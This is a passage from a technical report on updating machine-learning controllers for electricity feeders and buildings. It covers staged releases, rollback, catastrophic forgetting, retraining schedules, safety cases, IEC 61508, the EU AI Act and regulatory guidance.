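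Shadow mode is an easy way to find inputs that the training data lacked. It cannot reveal instability, though, because the old version stays in control and the new one's outputs never affect the voltage. For example, a new version with a gain of 3 is unstable on the longer route, but its output at a voltage of 1.01 would be to remove 0.6 megavars, which looks reasonable.

A staged release exposes such faults on a few feeders instead of all of them. Suppose a utility has 200 feeders, and ten of them can switch to a longer route. A random sample of two feeders has a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of twenty has a 66% chance. The owner should therefore choose the first feeders to cover every layout, and leave out any that supply a hospital. Even then, a week's trial in mild weather gives little evidence of how the update will behave in winter.

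Staging also limits how often a controller can change. If a version spends a week in shadow mode, a week on two feeders and a week on twenty, nightly retraining produces 21 versions in the meantime. Most of those versions can never reach the remaining feeders, so an owner who wants the protection of staging has to release far less often than nightly.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the controller, which may no longer suit the grid. A version from before the spread of rooftop solar, for instance, would bring back the overvoltage described in the first section. The fallback controller should take over first, and engineers should restore an old version only if it passes current tests. They also need to remove any data the bad version corrupted, or the next retraining may bring the fault back.

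Operators need to know about some changes too. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how people learn when to trust a system and then keep relying on that experience after an update has made it out of date. Telling them about every update would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose. On the feeder, operators can ignore a gain that moves from 1.00 to 1.01. They should hear about a move from 1 to 2, which makes the controller much less tolerant of false readings. (The next section covers when an update needs fresh legal approval.)

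### When learning should stop and how to resume

The owner needs separate switches for control, for parameter updates and for adding new records to the training data. A storm, a sensor fault and an attack call for different settings:

| Situation | Control | New data | Before learning resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | The learning controller may continue with fixed parameters while it is inside its operating domain | Label them and keep them for testing | Customers are reconnected and the switches are in known positions |
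| Sensor fault | A fallback that does not use the sensor | Discard that sensor's readings from the start of the fault | The repaired sensor agrees with a second measurement |
| Suspected attack | A fallback that uses only local readings | Hold back everything from the affected network | The security team confirms that the attackers are out and the records are sound |

In all three cases, parameter updates stop. This does little harm on most feeders. If demand grows by 0.5 MW a month, a frozen forecast takes five months to reach an error of 2.5 MW, at which point the voltage leaves the safe set.

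Simply switching learning back on after an alarm is a mistake, because bad data may have entered before it. Suppose a demand meter starts to read 3 MW too high on 1 June and the alarm comes after ten nightly updates. By then the slow learner from the first section has absorbed 40% of the error, so its estimate is 1.2 MW too high, enough to use up nearly half of the voltage margin. Engineers should go back to the version in use before 1 June, retrain it on the corrected records, and put it through the same tests as any other update.

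### Why old storms disappear from a controller

A neural network that trains on new data can lose skills it learned from old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control* (2025) raises this problem for heating and cooling controllers that engineers adapt to one building configuration after another.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by training simulated cars to park in four layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three learning methods lost the first skill soon after the second layout began. The third, which stores past experience and keeps training on it, retained the first skill until about step 1.25 million. Its store held one million steps, so by then new data had replaced half of the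 records from the first layout. When the researchers mixed all four layouts throughout training, every method learned them about as well as it had learned each one separately.

A feeder controller that stores 100,000 five-minute readings would have the same problem. Those readings cover 347 days, so they would no longer include a cold spell from two winters ago.

One common remedy for forgetting penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier skills. For one of the methods that forgot quickly, it reduced the average drop in success rate on earlier layouts from 90 to 76 percentage points at best. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that reported successes against forgetting usually come from much simpler tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits.

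Replaying old data works better, but the choice of data matters. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), which adapts a model of power flows to stressed grids, mixes new cases with old ones picked uniformly at random. If a ten-year archive contained one storm day, 10,000 records picked this way would include about three from the storm. An owner should select rare cases deliberately and protect them from being overwritten.

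Ordinary accuracy tests may even favour a forgetful model. He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, trained forecasts for 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers on 104 days of data, then updated them over about 570 days. The errors below are fractions of each site's rated or peak power:

| Update method | Error on the update period | Error in the following month | Increase in error on the original 104 days |
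|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.157 | 0.165 | None |
| Parameter penalty, with some familiar recent data | 0.112 | 0.135 | 208% |
| Replay of random old data | 0.086 | 0.159 | 108% |
| Replay of artificial data that imitate the old | 0.046 | 0.152 | 34% |

The method with the lowest error in the following month had tripled its error on the original data. He et al. suggest that some forgetting helps when the relation between weather and power has changed. But anyone who tested releases only on last month's data would choose this method without seeing that it had become less accurate on the original data.

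The same thing can happen on the feeder. Suppose a demand model learned last winter that backup heaters raise demand to 5.8 MW at −12 °C. In November, engineers retrain it on 90 days in which the temperature never fell below 5 °C and demand never exceeded 2 MW. Its average error on recent days falls. If its output levels off at 2 MW, the controller supplies 2 megavars the next time the temperature drops to −12 °C in the morning, and the voltage falls to 0.924.

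Every new version of the controller should have to pass a fixed set of rare cases, such as an unusually cold morning. Each case needs its own pass mark, because the average over twenty cases can improve while one of them gets dangerously worse. The set should store the weather, outages and switch positions rather than the old controller's actions, because the right response to the same storm may change once customers have solar panels. Engineers can then rerun each case on a current model of the grid.

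A test case should stay in use even after many versions have passed it, because the next update could still make the controller fail it. The training team will know these cases, so the withheld scenarios described in the section on verification are still necessary.

### A building controller that learns every night

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this process. It runs in five-minute cycles on one small computer in a hotel. A forecaster predicts temperatures, and a policy proposes positions for the valves that supply chilled water to the cooling units. The policy has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units since 19 September 2026, so its effect on comfort and energy use is still unknown.

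The version that started in September had fixed parameters. Its successor learns on the device:

1. During the day, the computer records each state, the action carried out and the result.
2. At 02:00, a copy of the policy trains for up to 10,000 steps on the day's records mixed with older ones, which takes about 45 minutes. A penalty keeps it close to a reference policy.
3. A separate program scores the copy on Sundays that were left out of its training. Among other things, it measures how far the proposals are from the existing controller's actions and whether the larger departures go in the physically right direction.
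4. If the copy is accepted, it replaces the old file in a single operation, known as an atomic swap, and takes over between two decisions. The controller therefore never runs a half-written version. Copying the old file back undoes the change.

Learning cannot change several of the limits. In each cycle, a valve command may differ from the last executed command by at most 10 percentage points, and only units listed as live can receive commands. A unit returns to shadow mode automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. That threshold may be tolerable for hotel rooms, but a voltage controller with the same threshold could spend more than half its time outside the safe set.

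The forecaster learns in every cycle, and five safeguards replace missing readings, clip values outside a plausible range, remove invalid numbers, limit the size of each learning step and reject faulty update cycles. Ali and colleagues replayed eighteen months of hotel data without any separate retraining, and the average error was 0.16 to 0.45 °C, depending on the type of unit. Three brief jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in the readings disturbed the forecasts for at most nine cycles, or 45 minutes.

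These checks protect mainly against brief faults. A sensor that reads 2 °C too high for a month stays inside the plausible range, so the forecaster will learn from its readings 288 times a day. Drift monitoring is planned.

The policy updated each night also needs to be compared with a fixed reference. In a sixty-day replay, the learning method as first specified drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller. The current trial requires the policy's median distance from one frozen version to stay within 5 points, but its results are not yet published. If the reference were reset to the latest version every night, the policy could shift by 5 points a night, pass the check each time, and be 50 points from where it started after ten nights.

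The choice of test days is another weakness. The hottest day of the year has only a one in seven chance of falling on a Sunday, and the published procedure includes no fixed set of rare cases.

Running in shadow mode has already revealed a gap in the training data, which only covered room units with their fans on. The fan was off in 23% of the readings from these units. Earlier tests had also caught an error that labelled 78 of the 104 units as active although the software was sending them no commands.

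Proving a benefit will take longer. Ali and colleagues calculate that an active trial needs about four weeks to establish a 10% energy saving, even with fairly wide uncertainty, and about four months to establish a 5% saving. If versions can be promoted nightly, up to 28 could run during those four weeks, and the measured saving would be an average over all of them.

### Retraining on a schedule, after an alarm or continuously

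Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple classifier. The table shows its accuracy after the pattern in artificial data changed, when the model stayed frozen between retrainings:

| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
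| When the detector ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The error threshold triggered at least two thirds of them in response to noise, before the change occurred, while ADWIN missed many gradual changes. The schedule did worse under recurring change, but the difference could be due to chance.

Models that also learned from every new example averaged about 77% across the three kinds of change, and retraining them as well made no practical difference. However, Dasari used no energy data and assumed that the correct answer arrives immediately.

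Delays can also cause a system to skip updates. When training and release took 520 steps but a new version was due every 500, the system skipped every second retraining. A utility that retrains nightly but needs a day and a half for tests and approval would also lose half of its updates.

Studies of real data have found mixed results from retraining after an alarm. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compared this approach with leaving models from 2020 unchanged, using heat demand in Munich. Retraining reduced the average error by 5% in 2021 and by 20% in 2024, but two of the eight types of model got worse.

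*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict failures in data centres. With a well-chosen detector, retraining after an alarm used up to 40% less computing energy than retraining on a schedule. However, one detector missed the drift in one dataset, and two others raised so many alarms in another that they used more energy than the schedule. The paper also recommends training only on recent data, which saved up to 25% of the energy and reduced accuracy by at most 1.5%. This is a poor trade-off for a controller, because the discarded data may contain the only example of a storm.

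None of these studies measured how often a controller left its safe set. Continuous learning gave the best accuracy in Dasari's runs, but it leaves no time to test each version before use. It is acceptable for a forecast whose errors a safety filter can contain, or for a few parameters inside a proven range, such as gains from 0.5 to 2.25 on the feeder. Everything else should change on a schedule slow enough to allow the full set of tests, and alarms should stop learning and start an investigation.

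### Updates inside a control network

Much of the software for releasing machine-learning models, known as MLOps, is designed for a central team that can reach every machine at any time. This is often impossible in operational technology, where owners restrict remote access to keep attackers out. Some install a data diode, which lets measurements leave the control network but lets nothing in. With a diode, a remote team can see that a new version is failing but cannot send a correction. The last tested version and the means to restore it must therefore be on site, and staff have to bring in new versions by a separate, controlled route.

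Maintenance windows delay updates further. If a power plant allows changes to its control software only during one planned outage a year, a finished update waits six months on average. Such a plant needs a controller that remains safe across a wide range of conditions without learning. The owner could also get advance approval for staff to adjust a few parameters within a set range between outages.

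Control equipment may stay in service for decades, while machine-learning software changes every few years. A saved version is useless if no remaining computer can run it, so the archive has to include the software it depends on, and the owner needs spare hardware. Old equipment may also lack the computing capacity to learn on site. The hotel policy needs about 5 GB of memory at night, whereas CISA's examples for local controllers are small models trained in advance.

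Sending one update to many sites creates the opposite danger, that a single fault could make them all fail at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand. If an update put the same fault in the voltage controllers on 200 feeders, they could all fail in the same storm, which would be much harder for a grid to absorb than 200 separate failures over a year.

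Learning at each site avoids that common fault but produces 200 different controllers, each needing its own tests. A workable compromise is to train and test one version centrally, release it in stages, and let each site adjust only a few parameters within proven limits.

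## Making the safety case and meeting the rules

A utility that lets the controller on each of 200 feeders adjust itself has to convince someone outside the project that all 200 are safe. Test reports alone aren't enough, because a reviewer can't tell from them which hazards the tests cover or what assumptions the tests depend on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The owner divides one top claim into narrower ones until a test, calculation or record can support each of them, and writes down the assumption that links each piece of evidence to its claim.

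A safety case can fail badly when its writers already believe the system is safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case's writers had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that a general belief that the aircraft was safe had turned the work into a paperwork exercise. Reviewers of a learning controller should therefore spend most of their time on the safety case's assumptions and ask what would make each one false.

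### A short case for the feeder

Suppose the policy is the proportional rule from the section on learning rules, and the learning algorithm adjusts its gain once a night. The top claim is that the policy, the safety filter and the fallback controller together keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 whenever the feeder is inside its operating domain. The hazard analysis supplies the sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What reopens it |
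|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: a voltage of 0.95 to 1.05 protects customers and equipment, and the inverters can hold it | Equipment ratings, relay settings and a capacity calculation | All the inverters are working | A new relay setting, a lost inverter or a wider range of demand |
| Run-time protection: the filter passes no action that could break the limits, and the fallback is stable on both routes | Invariance proof and bench tests | X is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the voltage reading is correct and recent | A change to the filter, the fallback, the meter or the feeder's layout |
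| Learning: the gain stays between 0.5 and 2.25, whatever the data | Stability proof and tests of the code that enforces the range | X is between 0.4 and 0.8 | A new learning algorithm, range or layout, but not a new gain inside the range |
| This version: it passes the rare cases and the withheld scenarios | Release tests | The simulator includes the mechanisms that matter | Every update |
| Monitoring: staff find out about a changed X or a faulty meter in time to act | Recorded data with known faults added | Test actions are large enough to reveal X | A new prediction model or alarm threshold |

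A new gain inside the safe range requires re-examining only the claim about this version. Replacing the proportional rule with a neural network also requires re-examining the claim about learning, because nobody has proved a safe range for the network's weights.

A change to the grid can require review of more of the safety case than a software update does. Suppose the utility starts using a third route, where X is 1.0. The filter's proof no longer holds, and the safe range for the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.8. A gain of 2, which was acceptable before, would no longer damp errors at all. A review process that starts only when someone releases new software would miss this, so network planners need to know which of their decisions affect the safety case.

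The filter and the range for the gain both depend on the same assumption about X, so they aren't independent layers of protection, and an owner can't multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail. The monitoring claim has to cover this shared weakness, which makes the occasional test actions part of the safety argument.

The table also leaves out falsified data. Suppose the owner adds a claim that the voltage stays within its limits even if an attacker shifts each reading by up to 0.02. The gain then has to stay between about 0.84 and 1.60, by the formula in the section on attacks. An update that raised the gain to 2 would satisfy the learning claim in the table but make the security claim false, so the approved range has to satisfy every claim.

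A safety case for a controller that changes every night goes out of date faster than people can rewrite it. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed dynamic safety cases, which tie the argument to measurements from the running system. On the feeder, the claim about run-time protection could include the latest estimate of X and its date, and the owner could treat the claim as unsupported once that estimate was a month old.

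### What IEC 61508 demands

Assessors of industrial safety systems often work from IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, which means protection that depends on electronic equipment doing its job. The standard is voluntary, but contracts and regulators can make it compulsory. The owner analyses the hazards, decides which safety functions the plant needs, and gives each one a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much risk it has to remove:

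| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware, which breaks at random. Software faults are present from the start, so the standard instead prescribes working methods, which get stricter as the level rises. Developers must trace each requirement through the design, the code and the tests. Before making any modification, they must analyse its impact and then return to the earliest development stage it affects.

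Adaptive software fits these rules badly. Individual weights can't be traced to requirements, because no engineer wrote requirements for them. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is also nearly useless. Test voltages of 0.99 and 1.01 run every line of a program that computes the two-neuron policy from the section on verification. This remains true after the update that added a dangerous third neuron, because the fault is in the parameters, not the code. The rule on modifications would require an impact analysis after every nightly update.

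At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. A controller that changes daily can't rely on its service record instead. By the statistical bound in the section on verification, even the weakest continuous target for SIL 1 needs about 34 years without a failure, and each version runs for only one day.

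Newer guidance is incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It also sorts AI methods by whether existing safety standards can cover them completely, only with additional measures, or not at all. A controller that adapts a single gain within a proven range probably belongs in the first group, and a large network that keeps learning may belong in the last.

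A three-part specification is meant to follow. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain the requirements, and the committee registered the project in May 2024. Part 2 is to give guidance, and Part 3 examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until all three parts are published, an owner and an assessor have to agree on what counts as enough evidence for a learned component.

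### Certify the filter, or the learner as well

The simpler strategy is to certify only the fixed safety filter and the fallback, and treat the learning controller as untrusted. The assessor examines two small programs once, and IEC 61508 already suits them. The owner can then change the learning algorithm as often as they like.

The main objection is that the filter's safety record depends on how often the learner proposes unsafe actions. As the section on safety filters showed, a filter that misses a small share of these proposals lets through more breaches as the learner gets worse. IEC 61508 also requires a safety function that is needed more than once a year to meet targets for dangerous failures per hour. A change in the learner can therefore invalidate the filter's certificate even if the filter has not changed.

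The standard partly covers this. An owner who doesn't build the ordinary control system as a safety system can't claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and needs data to support the claimed rate. Such data are hard to collect for a controller that changes every night. The practical solution is to set a maximum number of filter interventions in the certificate and stop the learning when the controller exceeds it.

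A filter also protects only against the hazards in its model. The feeder's filter would allow the voltage to swing from one limit to the other every five minutes. It would not detect extra wear on equipment or a conflict with a neighbour's controller. A margin wide enough to cover everything the model omits might block so many harmless actions that learning brings no benefit.

The alternative is to certify the learner too, within bounds the assessor has approved in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a precedent in medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for software that learns, which centres on a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer specifies the changes it expects and how to make them safely, then monitors performance in use.

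For the feeder, such a plan might allow gains from 0.84 to 1.60 and a change of at most 0.1 a night. The gain would then need at least eight nights to cross the whole range, which would give staff some time to notice a bad trend. The plan would also list the release tests that each version has to pass and the alarms that stop learning.

This works well for one gain, but it is hard to predict how a network will behave from limits on its thousands of weights. The plan then has to rely on the release tests, and if those miss a kind of failure, every later version can have it and still be covered by the assessor's approval. A more basic objection is that the bounds are based on the grid as it was when the assessor approved them. When a route with X = 1.0 is discovered, the plan no longer applies, even though this is when the owner most needs a new controller.

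For most owners, it makes sense to certify the filter and fallback first, then seek advance approval for a few parameters with proven ranges. A learner that needs more freedom should go through a full release each time it changes. This loses some of the benefit of adaptation, but no current method gives an assessor a good reason to approve thousands of changing weights in advance.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

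The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function.

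A learned safety filter would meet both descriptions. The feeder's learning controller is a harder case, because its failure could damage property but the feeder needs voltage control to work at all. An owner with a certified conventional filter could also argue that a failure of the learner endangers nobody. That argument would depend on the same evidence as the safety case. A recital can't override an article, so relying on the narrow reading without legal advice would be unwise.

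For infrastructure systems, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) carries out the conformity assessment itself. Unless the owner pays for an independent review, nobody outside the provider might therefore read the safety case closely until an accident is investigated.

Three groups of rules in the 2024 text matter most for an adaptive controller:

- **Continued learning.** Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs shape its own future inputs. The feeder had this problem in the first section, where good control produced data that fitted a wrong model as well as the right one.
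- **Changes after approval.** A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley summarise it as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.
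- **Serious incidents.** Under Article 73, the provider normally has 15 days to report one, 10 days after a death, and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have less to report here.

If the documentation for the feeder already covers gains from 0.84 to 1.60, changing the gain from 1.0 to 1.3 needs no new assessment, but switching to a neural network probably does. A utility that substantially modifies a vendor's controller takes on the provider's duties.

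The Act allows an incomplete first report because two days are too short to find the cause of most incidents. The investigation at the second Polish heat plant took more than three months. Until providers have informed the authorities, the Act also forbids them to alter the system in a way that could hinder a later investigation. A scheduled overnight retraining job could do that, so the system should automatically stop updates and save the version in use when an incident occurs. It is unclear whether a blackout that operators reverse within a day counts as irreversible.

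None of these duties applies to high-risk electricity systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the duties for the category that includes electricity now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new high-risk deadlines in 2027 and 2028. The later deadline, 2 August 2028, is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

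The amendments changed more than the dates, so an owner should check every provision above against the current wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each addition and deletion. Under the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. An owner who plans to use that exemption for an adaptive controller should keep a copy of the installed version as proof of the original design.

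### Duties in North America

NERC's reliability standards are binding on the bulk power grid, but generally not on local feeders. Some apply to the computers that run learning controllers, although none was written for such controllers. CIP-010, which covers configuration changes, requires utilities to record the software on their more important control systems and to authorise and document changes to it. For the most important systems, utilities must also test changes before putting them into service. Whether new weights count as new software is open to interpretation, but utilities should treat them as new software because a changed weight can do as much harm as a changed line of code.

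The US rule for changes to nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59, resembles approval in advance. An operator may change the plant without asking the regulator only if the change meets a list of conditions. One condition is that the change doesn't increase the frequency of a known accident more than minimally. To show that an update to a learned controller meets this condition, the operator must be able to estimate how often the controller fails.

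On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their use of AI every six months, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that the commission will use the answers to decide what regulation it needs. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the requirement as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. It doesn't set a safety standard for any controller.

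WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar inquiry, which would include the level of human oversight of each system.

### What governments and regulators advise

CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven partners in December 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it is the most useful official text for an owner, partly because it openly acknowledges the gaps. It warns that international AI standards are mostly suited to office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. It also advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

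The guidance advises owners to check whether an established technology would do before they turn to AI. On the feeder, a fixed gain of 1.67 keeps the voltage error within 0.015 on both routes, under the disturbances assumed earlier. A controller that always knew X exactly could do no better than 0.010. Learning the route could therefore tighten the error bound by at most 0.5% of nominal voltage, which hardly justifies the work described in this section. A good safety case should begin with this comparison, because some projects do not need a learning controller.

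CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that people remain responsible for functional safety. Where AI is actively changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. For the feeder, small changes of gain could go through automatically, while a change that would take the gain outside the approved range would wait for an engineer. Logs should identify the AI separately from other users and machines, so that investigators can tell which actions it took.

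The guidance also says that purchase contracts should require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to tell customers if they find that the AI can take inappropriate actions. The contracts should also let the operator control when those features are switched off. An owner who can't get these terms will struggle to support the claims about learning and monitoring, since both depend on knowing what the vendor has changed.

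NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations is also advisory and mainly covers tools that support control-room operators. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Dziho (2026) reports that Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in the ERCOT region, rates AI as a moderate risk. The talk recommends fitting AI into the existing NERC framework, with human review of AI's recommendations.

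Dziho also gives an example of how a headline figure can mislead a reviewer. A model that flags grid nodes at risk of voltage problems was right for 84% of 45 test cases, but it missed 5 of the 21 nodes (24%) that really were at risk. A safety claim about such a model should rest on that miss rate. The test also used a single snapshot of the grid with no equipment outages, so it doesn't show how well the model would work in a storm.

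In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that sets out shared principles and doesn't change any plant's licence. The regulators suggest judging a use of AI by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. An adaptive controller that acts directly on a reactor would rank near the top on both counts, whereas one that recommends maintenance dates would rank low. A nuclear operator who wants to use a learning controller would do better to start with maintenance recommendations, because engineers can compare months of them with what they found when they opened the machine.
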